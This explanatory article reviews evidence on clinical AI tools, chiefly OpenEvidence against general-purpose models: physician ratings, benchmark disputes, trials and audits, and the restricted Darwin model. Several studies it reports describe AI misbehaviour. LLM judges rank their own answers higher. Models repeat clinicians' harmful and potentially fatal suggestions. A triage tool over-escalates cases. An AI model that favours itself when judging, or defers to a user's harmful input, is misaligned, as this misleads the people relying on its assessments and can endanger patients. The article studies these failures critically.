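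The researchers started with questions from 7 to 14 June 2026. They removed follow-up questions, questions not in English, and requests for tasks such as translation, then drew 100 questions from each of 36 specialties. Half of the sampled questions included information about a patient. Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reworded every question to protect privacy. The 620 questions are those that at least one physician later rated.

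The study compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all of which could search the web. In each comparison, a physician saw a question from their own specialty and two answers side by side, in identical formatting and without the systems' names. For each of five qualities, the physician judged one answer much better or somewhat better than the other, or the two about equal. In all, 149 physicians from 36 states made 1,156 comparisons. Two-thirds of the physicians were assigned to see only the text of the answers, and their ratings form the main analysis. The rest also saw the citations.

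The choice between two answers can be hard. In one example from the study, the question is which laboratory tests a patient needs every year after weight-loss surgery. One answer groups the tests and explains why deficiencies can go unnoticed. The other is closer to a checklist and adds when to order less common tests, such as selenium. Both refer to the same specialty society's guidance. A surgeon who knows the subject might prefer the checklist, while a colleague who has to persuade a reluctant patient might want the explanation.

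The main result is the win difference, the share of comparisons a system wins minus the share it loses:

win difference = (wins − losses) / (all comparisons, including ties)

It runs from −100% to +100%. On accuracy, for example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%. The other 40.3% were ties, so the win difference between these two systems is about +30%. Feng and colleagues averaged each system's results over its three opponents:

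| Quality | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7% | −1.5% | −2.1% | −21.1% |
| Clinical utility | +29.6% | −13.7% | +3.5% | −19.4% |
| Source quality | +38.8% | −14.1% | −2.7% | −22.1% |
| Completeness | +30.9% | −3.8% | +3.1% | −30.2% |
| Verifiability | +26.2% | −8.6% | +0.5% | −18.0% |

OpenEvidence came first on every quality, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (*p* < 0.001 for each). The scores only compare the systems with each other, so +24.7% does not mean that OpenEvidence's answers were 24.7% more accurate, or that the other systems were often wrong. Every win for one system is a loss for another, so each row adds up to zero apart from rounding. A system can score well because its opponents are weak, and GPT-5.5 lost often enough to raise the other three systems' scores.

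Most of the lead on accuracy also came from mild preferences. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy fell from 24.7% to 9.6%, and Claude's rose to 2.8%. OpenEvidence kept more of its lead on clinical utility, where its win difference was 19.9%.

The source quality result is harder to interpret. In the main analysis, physicians judged which answer had more authoritative sources without seeing the citations, so they could rely only on guidelines or studies named in the text. When citations were shown, OpenEvidence's lead on source quality grew to 59.3% and its lead on verifiability to 59.7%. The larger leads may reflect a strength of a tool with licensed journals. The citations may also have revealed which answers came from OpenEvidence, since physicians who use it could recognize its citation style.

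### How far to trust the Feng result

OpenEvidence's role in the study is the most obvious concern. It supplied the questions, helped design the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians, but it did not control the analysis. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, they fixed the statistical plan in advance, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which. They also released the questions, answers and ratings, so others can check their work.

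OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 214 responded (1.8%) and 149 completed the survey (1.2%). Physicians with an OpenEvidence account were almost twice as likely to respond as those without one. Those who like the product may have been more eager to help, and regular users may prefer the kind of answer they are used to.

About half the raters had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 33.8% among those raters and 22.6% among the rest. Familiarity with OpenEvidence may therefore explain some of its lead, but not most of it. This comparison can't show how the 98% of invited physicians who didn't take part would have rated the answers.

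Length is another possible source of bias, because raters may take a longer answer for a better one. Every system had a positive win difference on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, which probably explains much of its last place. Length explains less of OpenEvidence's first place, since its answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and it still had a win difference of 17.2% when its answer was shorter. The three general-purpose models were all below −20% when theirs were shorter.

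Agreement between raters was as modest as at NYU. Feng and colleagues measured it with weighted kappa, which, like alpha, compares disagreement with what chance would produce. Kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities but only 0.09 for verifiability, so the verifiability result rests on ratings that agreed little more than chance would produce. The raters were within one step of each other on the five-step scale about 75% of the time, but random ratings would be that close 52% of the time.

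### LLM judges compared with physicians

Feng and colleagues also gave the same pairs of answers to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 and asked each to act as the judge. The LLM judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the rest. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau. Four systems form six pairs, and tau compares the number of pairs that the judge and the physicians put in the same order (*C*) with the number they put in opposite orders (*D*):

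*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / 6

| Judge | Average *τ* | Pairs in the same order, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 |
| All three as a jury | −0.067 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 |

A random ranking would order three pairs correctly on average, so the jury did no better than chance. GPT-5.5 did worse because it favored its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, whereas physicians ranked it last. The LLM judges also found larger differences between the systems than the physicians did.

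A model that prefers its own answers might simply be right about them. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dealt with this by holding the answer fixed. Eight general-purpose models answered all 620 Real-POCQi questions, and each then ranked the eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The bias of a model is:

bias = (average rank the other seven judges give its answer) − (rank it gives that answer itself)

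All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions. This bias appeared with and without a grading rubric, and it shrank only slightly when Ansari and colleagues told the judges which model had written each answer.

This matters for the HealthBench part of the NYU study, where the three judges were the same three models that came out ahead. Majority voting limits the bias, since a model's vote for itself decides the result only if a competing model votes the same way. Neither OpenEvidence nor UpToDate was among the judges. But LLM judges generally ranked OpenEvidence first in the Feng study, so LLM grading doesn't necessarily put it at a disadvantage. The physicians in the NYU study also put the general-purpose models ahead.

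### Why the two studies disagree

The physician ratings in the two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | NYU study | Feng study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | 100 put to NYU's private GPT | 620 put to OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12, with no known matching by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
| Scoring | each answer separately, from 1 to 4 | two answers side by side |
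| Qualities found in only one study | safety, clarity | clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| OpenEvidence version | February 2026, through the website | June 2026, through an API |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |

Clinicians may take different kinds of questions to different tools, and each study used questions meant for one side's product. Oermann told STAT News that the NYU questions tended to be short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer (Palmer, 2026, *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*). Length is unlikely to be the full explanation, because none of the 20 randomly sampled questions that Feng and colleagues printed is longer than a sentence.

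Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison on 187 HealthBench questions, which partly tests whether the source of the questions mattered. OpenEvidence still led on all five qualities, although its win difference on accuracy fell to 14.1%. At NYU, it had trailed every general-purpose model on HealthBench by at least 14 points. The two comparisons had opposite results on the same benchmark, so something other than the source of the questions must matter. Questions from its own users probably did help OpenEvidence, since its lead was larger on them.

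Any physician can tell whether an answer is well organized, but specialists are more likely to notice subtle errors. This could have given clarity, OpenEvidence's weak point, more weight in the NYU ratings. Neither study can test this, because neither had specialists and non-specialists rate the same answers.

The two studies rated different qualities, and each choice favored a different side. NYU scored clarity, on which OpenEvidence did worst, but not sources. Feng and colleagues asked about sources and verifiability, where a tool built on a library should do well, but not clarity. The studies' findings on correctness are closer than their headlines suggest. NYU found OpenEvidence comparable, and Feng and colleagues found it ahead, mostly by mild preferences. Side-by-side comparison also picks up differences that separate scores miss, since an NYU rater who thought two answers both deserved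 a 4 had no way to say which was better.

The way the researchers collected the answers may also have affected clarity. The NYU team had to enter each question by hand on OpenEvidence's website. Feng and colleagues had access to an API, a direct connection for software, and chose it because copying answers from the website can spoil the formatting or cut off text. A reviewer suggested that the NYU team match the length or format of the answers, but the team declined, arguing that layout is part of what clinicians get from a product. That is reasonable if the raters saw the same layout as a user would, but an answer that lost its structure in copying would look more confusing than the original.

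OpenEvidence did better in the Feng study than in the earlier NYU study. Newer general-purpose models can't explain this, since better competitors should have made it do worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in both studies, beat OpenEvidence at NYU and lost to it in the Feng study. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but the company has published no version numbers to check this against. GPT fell from second place to last, probably because GPT-5.5 wrote such short answers.

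Testing the scoring method directly would not be difficult, since the Feng answers are public and twelve new physicians could score them one at a time on the NYU scale. If OpenEvidence still came first, the scoring method would not explain the difference between the two studies' results. Only NYU can run the reverse experiment, because it has kept its 100 questions private. For now, the most likely explanation is a combination of questions from OpenEvidence's own users, a format that hid its weakness in clarity, and perhaps a better product by June.

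### The dispute over the *Nature Medicine* paper

OpenEvidence publicly criticized the NYU paper and, in a letter to the journal's editors, called for a retraction and an apology. According to Palmer, it also contacted Feng's group three days after publication to propose another comparison. Some of its objections to the paper are much stronger than others.

OpenEvidence's main objection was contamination. It argued that general-purpose models had seen the MedQA and HealthBench questions and answers during training. Nadler said OpenEvidence had made an "active choice" not to train on them. One of the journal's reviewers had raised the same problem before publication, and the NYU team responded by adding the 100 real questions, which had never been public. The systems fell into the same two groups on those questions. Contamination may have inflated the general-purpose models' scores on the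 public benchmarks, but it can't explain their lead on the private questions.

OpenEvidence also objected to HealthBench's rubrics. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes its complaint that one answer scored 20% worse for lacking a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the Wolters Kluwer division that owns UpToDate, argued that LLM judges "tend to reward family resemblance". The findings of Ansari and colleagues support his claim. The NYU team largely conceded the point during peer review, and in the final text they treat the physicians' ratings as the primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

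OpenEvidence also complained that the team added the real questions only after the reviewers criticized the first version. That is true, but peer review is meant to prompt such additions, and this one is the strongest part of the paper. OpenEvidence made a stronger point when it said that the team had not explained how it selected the questions. The team describes them as a sample of anonymous queries and published only some of them with the rating scale, so outsiders can't judge whether they are typical. UpToDate made a similar criticism in a statement to the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, calling the sample limited and non-reproducible and saying the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard.

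OpenEvidence's most serious accusation was that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said that they had asked for API access to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that the team first submitted the paper on 1 December 2025. Oermann said that the team stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests as the rules require. The 2025 preprint lists his consulting work for Google, which makes Gemini, and his shares in three companies. Public information doesn't yet establish whether the alleged request took place or should have been disclosed. An undisclosed conflict would justify checking the study closely, but it would not show that the twelve physicians, who didn't know which system they were rating, got their ratings wrong.

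Outside experts were less troubled by the paper. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that large general models often outperform smaller specialized ones once they can take in data from the specialty. But she thought an overall rating would favor the general models because they are more fluent. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a Boston research center, said the study was in line with much of the evaluation literature. Both found the real clinical questions the most compelling part of the study. Rodman uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

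The company has also been inconsistent about benchmarks. It advertised its perfect score on the USMLE sample exam in 2025, and Kucharski quotes an investor as saying "if you live by the benchmark, you die by the benchmark". In July 2026, Nadler said OpenEvidence would give researchers access only case by case, and not for multiple-choice tests. In September, the company announced Darwin's perfect score on MedQA.

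### Later comparisons

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) supports the idea that OpenEvidence's rank depends on the task. The researchers tested ten systems on Chinese-language material and accessed OpenEvidence through its website. Each system's score is the share of rubric points it earns, and an answer with a safety-critical error earns none.

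OpenEvidence came seventh of ten systems, with a score of 0.363, on 852 standardized cases that state the clinical question and supply the facts needed to answer it. It came first, with 0.447, on 365 cases built from real laboratory reports, where the system has to work out what is wrong. It was especially good at calculations and at applying evidence to the patient. Eight of the other nine systems did worse on the laboratory reports than on the standardized cases, and one did about the same. Baichuan-M4 came second on the laboratory reports, with 0.374.

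An automated grader scored the answers. On a sample of the laboratory cases, it matched the majority verdict of three physicians on 94.5% of the individual criteria. Zhao and colleagues caution that the two sets of cases also differ in format and rubrics, so the type of task may not be the only reason for the change in rank. It is unclear whether they used OpenEvidence before or after the September release.

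No published blind comparison by physicians had included Osler, Sackett, Snow or Darwin by early December 2026. Osler would be the easiest to add. Researchers could ask it the 620 Real-POCQi questions and have specialists compare its answers with the stored ones from June. The comparison would also show whether clinicians got a better product in September.

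## Studies of the product in use

A better AI model doesn't always lead to better care, because the physician using it may ask too narrow a question, overlook a good suggestion or accept a bad one. Benchmarks don't test for these mistakes. The studies closer to everyday use all predate the September release, so they concern general-purpose models or the earlier OpenEvidence product.

### A randomized experiment with 101 physicians

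In April 2026, Wu and colleagues tested whether AI helps generalist physicians with the cases in their NOHARM benchmark. They recruited 105 board-certified US physicians through social media and hospital mailing lists. They excluded two who didn't finish and two who spent less than one minute or more than 28 minutes per case. About half of the remaining 101 worked at academic medical centers, and 47 said they used AI daily or often.

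Each physician wrote plans for six patients, two under each of three conditions:

- **Conventional resources:** web searches and reference works, but no AI tools
- **AI-assisted:** a chat window with GPT-5.4
- **Any resource:** anything the physician liked, including AI chatbots and clinical products such as OpenEvidence

This produced 606 plans, 202 per condition. An LLM judge scored them by severity-weighted F1, as it did the models' answers. The researchers then separated the effect of the condition from differences between physicians and between cases:

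score = average + condition + physician + case + random error

Every physician worked under all three conditions, so an unusually thorough physician could not skew the results toward one of them. The analysis also adjusted for specialty, experience and the order of the cases.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources (*p* < 0.05 after correction). The gains were modest, and assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone.

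One reason is that only 72 of the 101 physicians with access to GPT-5.4 sent it any messages. The gap was larger when Wu and colleagues compared plans by actual AI use instead of by assigned condition, but that comparison is not randomized, and the physicians who chose to use AI may have been more careful to begin with.

### Why physicians with AI scored below AI alone

The physicians who did use GPT-5.4 had short conversations, averaging 1.8 messages per case. Longer conversations didn't produce better plans. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physician then left out of the plan.

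The physicians also thought of things that GPT-5.4 missed. Take the earlier patient with a bladder infection, who needs an antibiotic (weight 24), a urine test (8) and advice on when to come back (8). Suppose the physician omits the test, while the AI omits the advice and adds an unnecessary scan (1):

| Plan | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| AI alone | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
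| Both combined | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Wu and colleagues did a similar calculation with the real plans and found that if the physicians had adopted every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. This doesn't mean that physicians should adopt every recommendation, because the score barely penalizes unnecessary care and so favors long plans. A busy physician may also provide routine counselling without including it in a written plan, although the instructions asked for complete plans.

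Other research has found the same difficulty in combining people and AI. The medical reference service epocrates summarizes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which collaboration improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. It also reports that 75% of studies on algorithmic advice found some aversion to it, which was strongest among experts. Physicians who know their field well may therefore be the least inclined to take a good suggestion from an AI.

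The opposite problem is an AI that agrees too readily. Clinicians often include their own suspicions in a question, whereas a benchmark usually presents only the case. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of including clinicians' views in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published case records and 21 configurations of eight general-purpose models. Each model first worked on a case without clinician input, then saw the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

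When an expert's list of diagnoses contained the correct one, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain came from copying the list. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones, and Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%. Running each model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Lopez and colleagues also tried telling three models that the clinician was unsure, which recovered some of the lost accuracy.

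A physician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask for it before suggesting a diagnosis to the LLM. The study did not include OpenEvidence. There, a clinician's suspicion becomes part of the search, so it may influence which papers the system finds as well as how the LLM interprets them.

### What the experiment shows about OpenEvidence

In a press release of 20 July, OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in the any-resource condition had used its product for 22.3% of their responses, compared with 19.8% for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and all other "external" AI chatbots combined. The researchers did not assign anyone to use OpenEvidence, so the experiment can't show whether it improves physicians' plans.

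These figures correspond to 45 and 40 of the 202 responses in that condition. A difference of five could easily be due to chance, especially since each physician contributed two responses.

The word "external" excludes the GPT-5.4 chat that the researchers provided. Wu and colleagues recorded 222 cases in which a physician sent that chat at least one message. The 72 physicians who used it had two AI-assisted cases each, 144 in total. The other 78 must come from the any-resource condition, unless some physicians broke the rules and used the chat in the condition without AI. Physicians therefore used GPT-5.4 for at least 39% of the any-resource responses, well above OpenEvidence's 22.3%.

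The press release's headline omits the word "external" and says that physicians chose OpenEvidence "over every other AI chatbot combined". That appears to be false, because GPT-5.4 had a higher figure. But GPT-5.4 had the advantage of being part of the study's own website, so its figure doesn't prove that physicians preferred it.

OpenEvidence called these choices real-world data and "the most demanding metric of a clinical tool", but the physicians were writing plans for reconstructed cases in a study. The release has no information on how good their plans were. Wu and colleagues found that only some of the tools physicians chose were associated with better scores. That association is weak evidence about a tool, because physicians picked their own tools and could use several at once.

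The release also advises readers to take the NOHARM benchmarks "with a grain of salt" because they are not peer reviewed, although its own figures come from the same paper. Among OpenEvidence's competitors, Doximity had already claimed first place on the benchmarks for its assistant, and AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) made the same claim for the AMBOSS assistant.

### Trials and pilot studies of OpenEvidence

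One randomized trial, Montefiore Medical Center's *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*, compares OpenEvidence with GPT-4. It enrolled 41 internal medicine residents and attending physicians in New York and Boston and ended in December 2025. Each participant used one of the two tools to solve cases based on real patients in a single 90-minute video session. Scorers who didn't know which tool each participant had used graded the responses. The registry entry, last updated in August 2026, lists no results.

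Even when results appear, they will answer a limited question. Every participant had an AI tool, so the trial can't show whether OpenEvidence is better than no AI. It is also small. With about 20 physicians per group and one overall score for each, the smallest difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting is:

2.8 × √(2/20.5) ≈ 0.9 standard deviations

That is a large effect, so the trial would probably miss a moderate difference between OpenEvidence and GPT-4 in either direction. Both tools have also changed since 2025.

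*Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, examined whether OpenEvidence adapts its answers to where the clinician works. In June and July 2025, 11 clinicians in six countries asked it about ten common conditions, starting each question with their country, institution and role. The clinicians, who also wrote the paper, then rated the answers in their own specialties.

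Raters considered 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate. Comprehensiveness was weaker, with 73% of the ratings in the top two categories. The answers did not adapt well to location. Most references came from the United States and none from the Global South, and the suggested diagnoses for a child with fever in Kenya did not include malaria.

Malaria is a serious omission because it can kill a young child quickly and a blood test can detect it. An American physician would rarely need the reminder for a patient who hasn't travelled, so the same answer could be adequate in Houston but dangerous in Nairobi. A benchmark based on American practice would not reveal this problem.

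The comparison between countries is based on few ratings, 21 from the United States and 59 from elsewhere. US clinicians agreed more strongly that the plans followed guidelines (*p* = 0.02) and that the references included local experts (*p* < 0.0001). The study asked ten such questions, and only the difference in local references would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Still, the missing malaria diagnosis and the American references deserve attention now that OpenEvidence is expanding into low- and middle-income countries with Anthropic. Repeating the study with Osler would show whether these problems persist.

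### Audits of citations and triage advice

OpenEvidence rarely, if ever, invents a reference. Lotan and colleagues found no confirmed fabrications among the 4,979 citations they checked. If the citations were independent, this result would put the fabrication rate below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700, with 95% confidence. Most of the citations were recent and came from high-impact journals.

A real paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it, for instance if the trial enrolled adults and the patient is a child. The audit did not test for this, and physicians are unlikely to check dozens of citations themselves. In a follow-up, specialists could read the papers cited in a random sample of sentences and judge whether each paper supports its sentence.

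Triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, is easier to test because each case has an expected answer. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence a test that other researchers had used on ChatGPT Health, a consumer product. Clinicians had written 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and the other with objective clinical data. Each version had 16 variations, which changed details such as the patient's demographics, making 960 prompts. Half described clear cases and half borderline ones.

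OpenEvidence recommended a level of care in 449 of the 480 clear cases, and 71.3% of these recommendations were correct. The errors were mostly on the side of caution:

| Error | OpenEvidence, symptoms only | OpenEvidence, with clinical data | OpenEvidence, overall | ChatGPT Health, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rated too low | 25% | 0% | 12.5% | 51.6% |
| Patient who could stay home rated too high | 78.7% | 57.8% | 68.0% | 64.8% |

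OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health had in an earlier study, but it was no better at recognizing patients who could safely stay home. It also did not choose a triage level in 65 of the 960 responses, all for non-urgent patients described only by their symptoms.

For a physician, the most useful finding is that OpenEvidence missed a quarter of emergencies when given only symptoms, but none when it also had objective clinical data. A clinician who types a short question may leave out the measurement that reveals the danger. Connecting OpenEvidence to patients' records could therefore make its advice safer, provided the system finds the relevant data.

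Some prompts contained an anchoring statement, a remark that could bias the judgment of urgency. These statements had influenced ChatGPT Health but had no clear effect on OpenEvidence. The odds ratio was 1.08, where 1 means no effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 1.88, so the test can't rule out a moderate effect. It also doesn't show whether a physician's mistaken diagnosis would sway OpenEvidence, a problem Lopez and colleagues found in other models.

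### When a new trial overturns older ones

A system can cite real, relevant papers and still give outdated advice. In Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic*, Alex Knapp, a student at the University of Chicago, explains how this could happen with stents for stable angina, chest pain that comes on predictably with exertion. In 2007, the COURAGE trial found that adding stenting to medication prevented no more deaths or heart attacks than medication alone. This challenged the long-held view that opening the blocked artery was the obvious treatment. A later trial, ISCHEMIA, strengthened the case against routine stenting.

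Soon after the COURAGE trial, most papers on the subject still supported stents. A search that ranks papers only by how closely their subject matter matches the question gives the new trial no advantage over the older studies it contradicts, because papers for and against stents discuss the same arteries, symptoms and procedure.

Suppose 100 papers match the question equally well, 95 older ones that support stents and five newer ones that don't. If the system picks ten of them at random, the chance that it gets none of the newer papers is:

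(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.58

More than half of such searches would return only papers supporting the old view. When a search includes a newer paper, the LLM may still need to give one large randomized trial more weight than nine weaker studies. Knapp cites research by Javadi and colleagues in which contradictory documents lowered the accuracy of RAG systems by up to 20%.

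Knapp cites a count in which about 13% of the articles that made claims about medical practice in one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine* reversed an existing practice.

Knapp's remedy is to rank papers by date, study design, sample size and source as well as similarity. But if the system favors recent papers too strongly, a small new study could displace a large older trial that is still the best evidence.

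The stent example is an illustration, not a test of OpenEvidence. A reader of the article asked OpenEvidence about it and posted the reply. According to that reply, the system weights study design and date and points out disagreements in the literature. That may be true, but an LLM's description of its own system is not reliable evidence of how the system works, and OpenEvidence has not disclosed its ranking method.

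The EvidenceGrade feature, which rates the cited evidence, can't fully solve this problem because it can't grade a paper that the search missed. An answer based on several good older trials might get a high grade just after a better trial has overturned their findings. Clinicians can guard against this by checking the dates of the citations and asking for recent studies that contradict the answer.

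Researchers could test for this failure with past reversals. They would give the search engine only papers published up to a few months after the decisive trial, ask the clinical question, and check whether the answer mentions the trial. Repeating this with later cutoff dates would show how long after the trial the system starts to mention it.

### What usage shows about quality

Physicians find OpenEvidence useful enough to return to. Estimates of how many use it vary, perhaps partly because they count different things. Spichak reports a company estimate of 40% of physicians, while EMARKETER puts the share at about two-thirds of US physicians. EMARKETER also cites a March 2026 Doximity report in which 74% of physicians said they used AI daily, up ten percentage points in a year.

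In its July press release, OpenEvidence argued that physicians' daily use "cannot be bought, bundled, or engineered into a workflow" and must be earned through accurate answers. Accuracy surely matters, since physicians would probably abandon a tool they often caught in obvious mistakes. But convenience could explain much of OpenEvidence's growth. The tool is free, fast and easy to search, and in December the company offered to build it into every US hospital's record system at no charge.

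Usage is an especially poor guide to omissions, the most common kind of severe error in the NOHARM study. A physician or pharmacist is likely to notice a tenfold error in a drug dose. But if the answer leaves out a necessary test, the patient may get worse weeks later under another doctor's care, in which case the physician who asked the question never learns of the mistake and has no reason to stop using the product.

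Blind comparisons such as the one by Feng and colleagues avoid some of these problems, but very few of the physicians invited to that study took part.

Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician at Georgetown University Hospital, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general-purpose models, partly because of its layout and references. He also said it would be "crazy", and a huge waste of resources, to follow every recommendation for every patient. His complaint is consistent with the triage test, in which OpenEvidence often recommended more urgent care than patients needed. One physician's experience can't show how common the problem is, but it illustrates how following all the advice of a tool that rarely misses anything could still waste resources.

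### Evidence on patient outcomes

None of these studies measured patient outcomes. Spichak reported in July 2026 that data linking such products to clinical outcomes were lacking. MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told him there was insufficient evidence that any of these systems would improve outcomes. More broadly, BABL AI's *Clinical AI Enters a New Phase, Stanford–Harvard Report Finds* reports that a review of 500 medical AI studies found that nearly half relied on exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

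Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers on the NOHARM study, thinks it may be wrong to expect OpenEvidence to affect outcomes. He considers OpenEvidence and UpToDate reference materials, and told Spichak that nobody expects a reference work necessarily to affect outcomes. This is a fair point about looking up a drug dose, but it is less convincing when a product recommends a plan for a particular patient, as OpenEvidence now often does.

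Measuring outcomes would require a large trial, because most answers change little about a patient's care. Suppose 15% of patients return to the hospital within 30 days, and OpenEvidence reduces this to 14%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need this many patients in each group:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.01² ≈ 19,400

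The real number would be higher, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. The free record integration makes such a trial more feasible. Hospitals that accept it could switch it on in random order, and researchers could compare those that already have it with those still waiting.

The same trial could also measure effects closer to the physician's decision, such as whether prescriptions follow guidelines, how many tests physicians order, and how often they later correct a diagnosis. Measuring these effects would require fewer patients, and would show whether OpenEvidence prevents omissions and whether it also leads to unnecessary care.

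## Why access to Darwin is restricted

OpenEvidence keeps Darwin from ordinary users because it considers medical capability dual-use. According to van Weelie, the company worries that a model reasoning at the frontier of virology, immunology and human genetics could speed up research relevant to biological weapons or help people edit the human germline outside mainstream oversight. Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so a child born afterwards carries the change and can pass it on.

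These dangers need different safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about making viruses more dangerous, but a question that would help with germline editing may look harmless. A clinical geneticist and someone planning to edit an embryo could both ask which change in a gene causes a disease and what else the gene does. The second person would still need a fertility laboratory and experience in editing embryos. He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the first birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, edited the embryos without using an LLM.

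### Who can use Darwin

Anyone who wants to use Darwin has to apply to OpenEvidence. Fierce Healthcare reports that the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD) already has access, along with OpenEvidence's research collaborators and accredited academics who study AI. Van Weelie describes the academics more narrowly, as people who benchmark the safety of clinical AI. According to TechTarget, these groups can use the model only for specific applications. OpenEvidence has not publicly explained how it vets applicants or what they must agree to.

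OpenEvidence has not said which safeguards its partners must validate before Darwin's capabilities reach the public models, which tests those safeguards must pass, or who decides whether they have passed. NORD, a patient organization, is well placed to judge whether Darwin helps with rare diseases, but testing whether Darwin would help someone misuse a virus requires virologists and people practised in getting around a model's refusals. The company may have such people among its research collaborators, but it has not named any.

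The restriction also limits who can check Darwin's benchmark scores, because OpenEvidence decides which researchers get access. Van Weelie advises readers to treat the scores as claims until the academic partners report their own results.

### Medical knowledge and laboratory skill

A model can be excellent at medicine without being much use to someone who wants to misuse biology. A physician treating influenza has to recognize the disease, choose a drug and notice when the patient gets worse, while a virologist has to keep the virus alive in the laboratory and work out why an experiment failed. Much of the virologist's skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and rarely write down. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities, dangers and safeguards, OpenAI says this kind of laboratory skill is probably one of the main obstacles for a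 novice trying to create a biological threat.

Darwin's four benchmarks barely test laboratory knowledge. The MedQA question about the jittery newborn tests understanding of how insulin and glucose behave in pregnancy, and NOHARM tests knowledge of what a physician should do for a patient. Darwin could get the same scores with expert or poor laboratory knowledge.

Access to the medical literature doesn't fully explain the restriction either. More than a million verified clinicians already use Osler, Sackett and Snow, which search OpenEvidence's library. If Darwin is more dangerous, the added danger must come from what it can do with the papers or from the information it can provide without them.

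### What tests of hazardous biology have found

Developers measure this kind of knowledge with separate tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, created the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about problems in laboratory experiments. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. The chance of guessing correctly is about 6% with four statements and 0.1% with ten. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1%.

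In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on its test, higher than any expert who had taken it, although experts often answer only some of the questions. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the same questions and three other sets before releasing it in September. For three of the four tests, OpenAI's threshold is a score that about one expert in five exceeds. For the fourth, which has 60 questions, the threshold is the score someone would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

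| Test | Questions | OpenAI's threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column is an upper limit. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a low score can reflect either missing knowledge or refusals. On the 60-question test, the two scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 questions that Astra refused or did not fully answer. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly (86%), which suggests that it has the knowledge of an expert group but withholds some of it.

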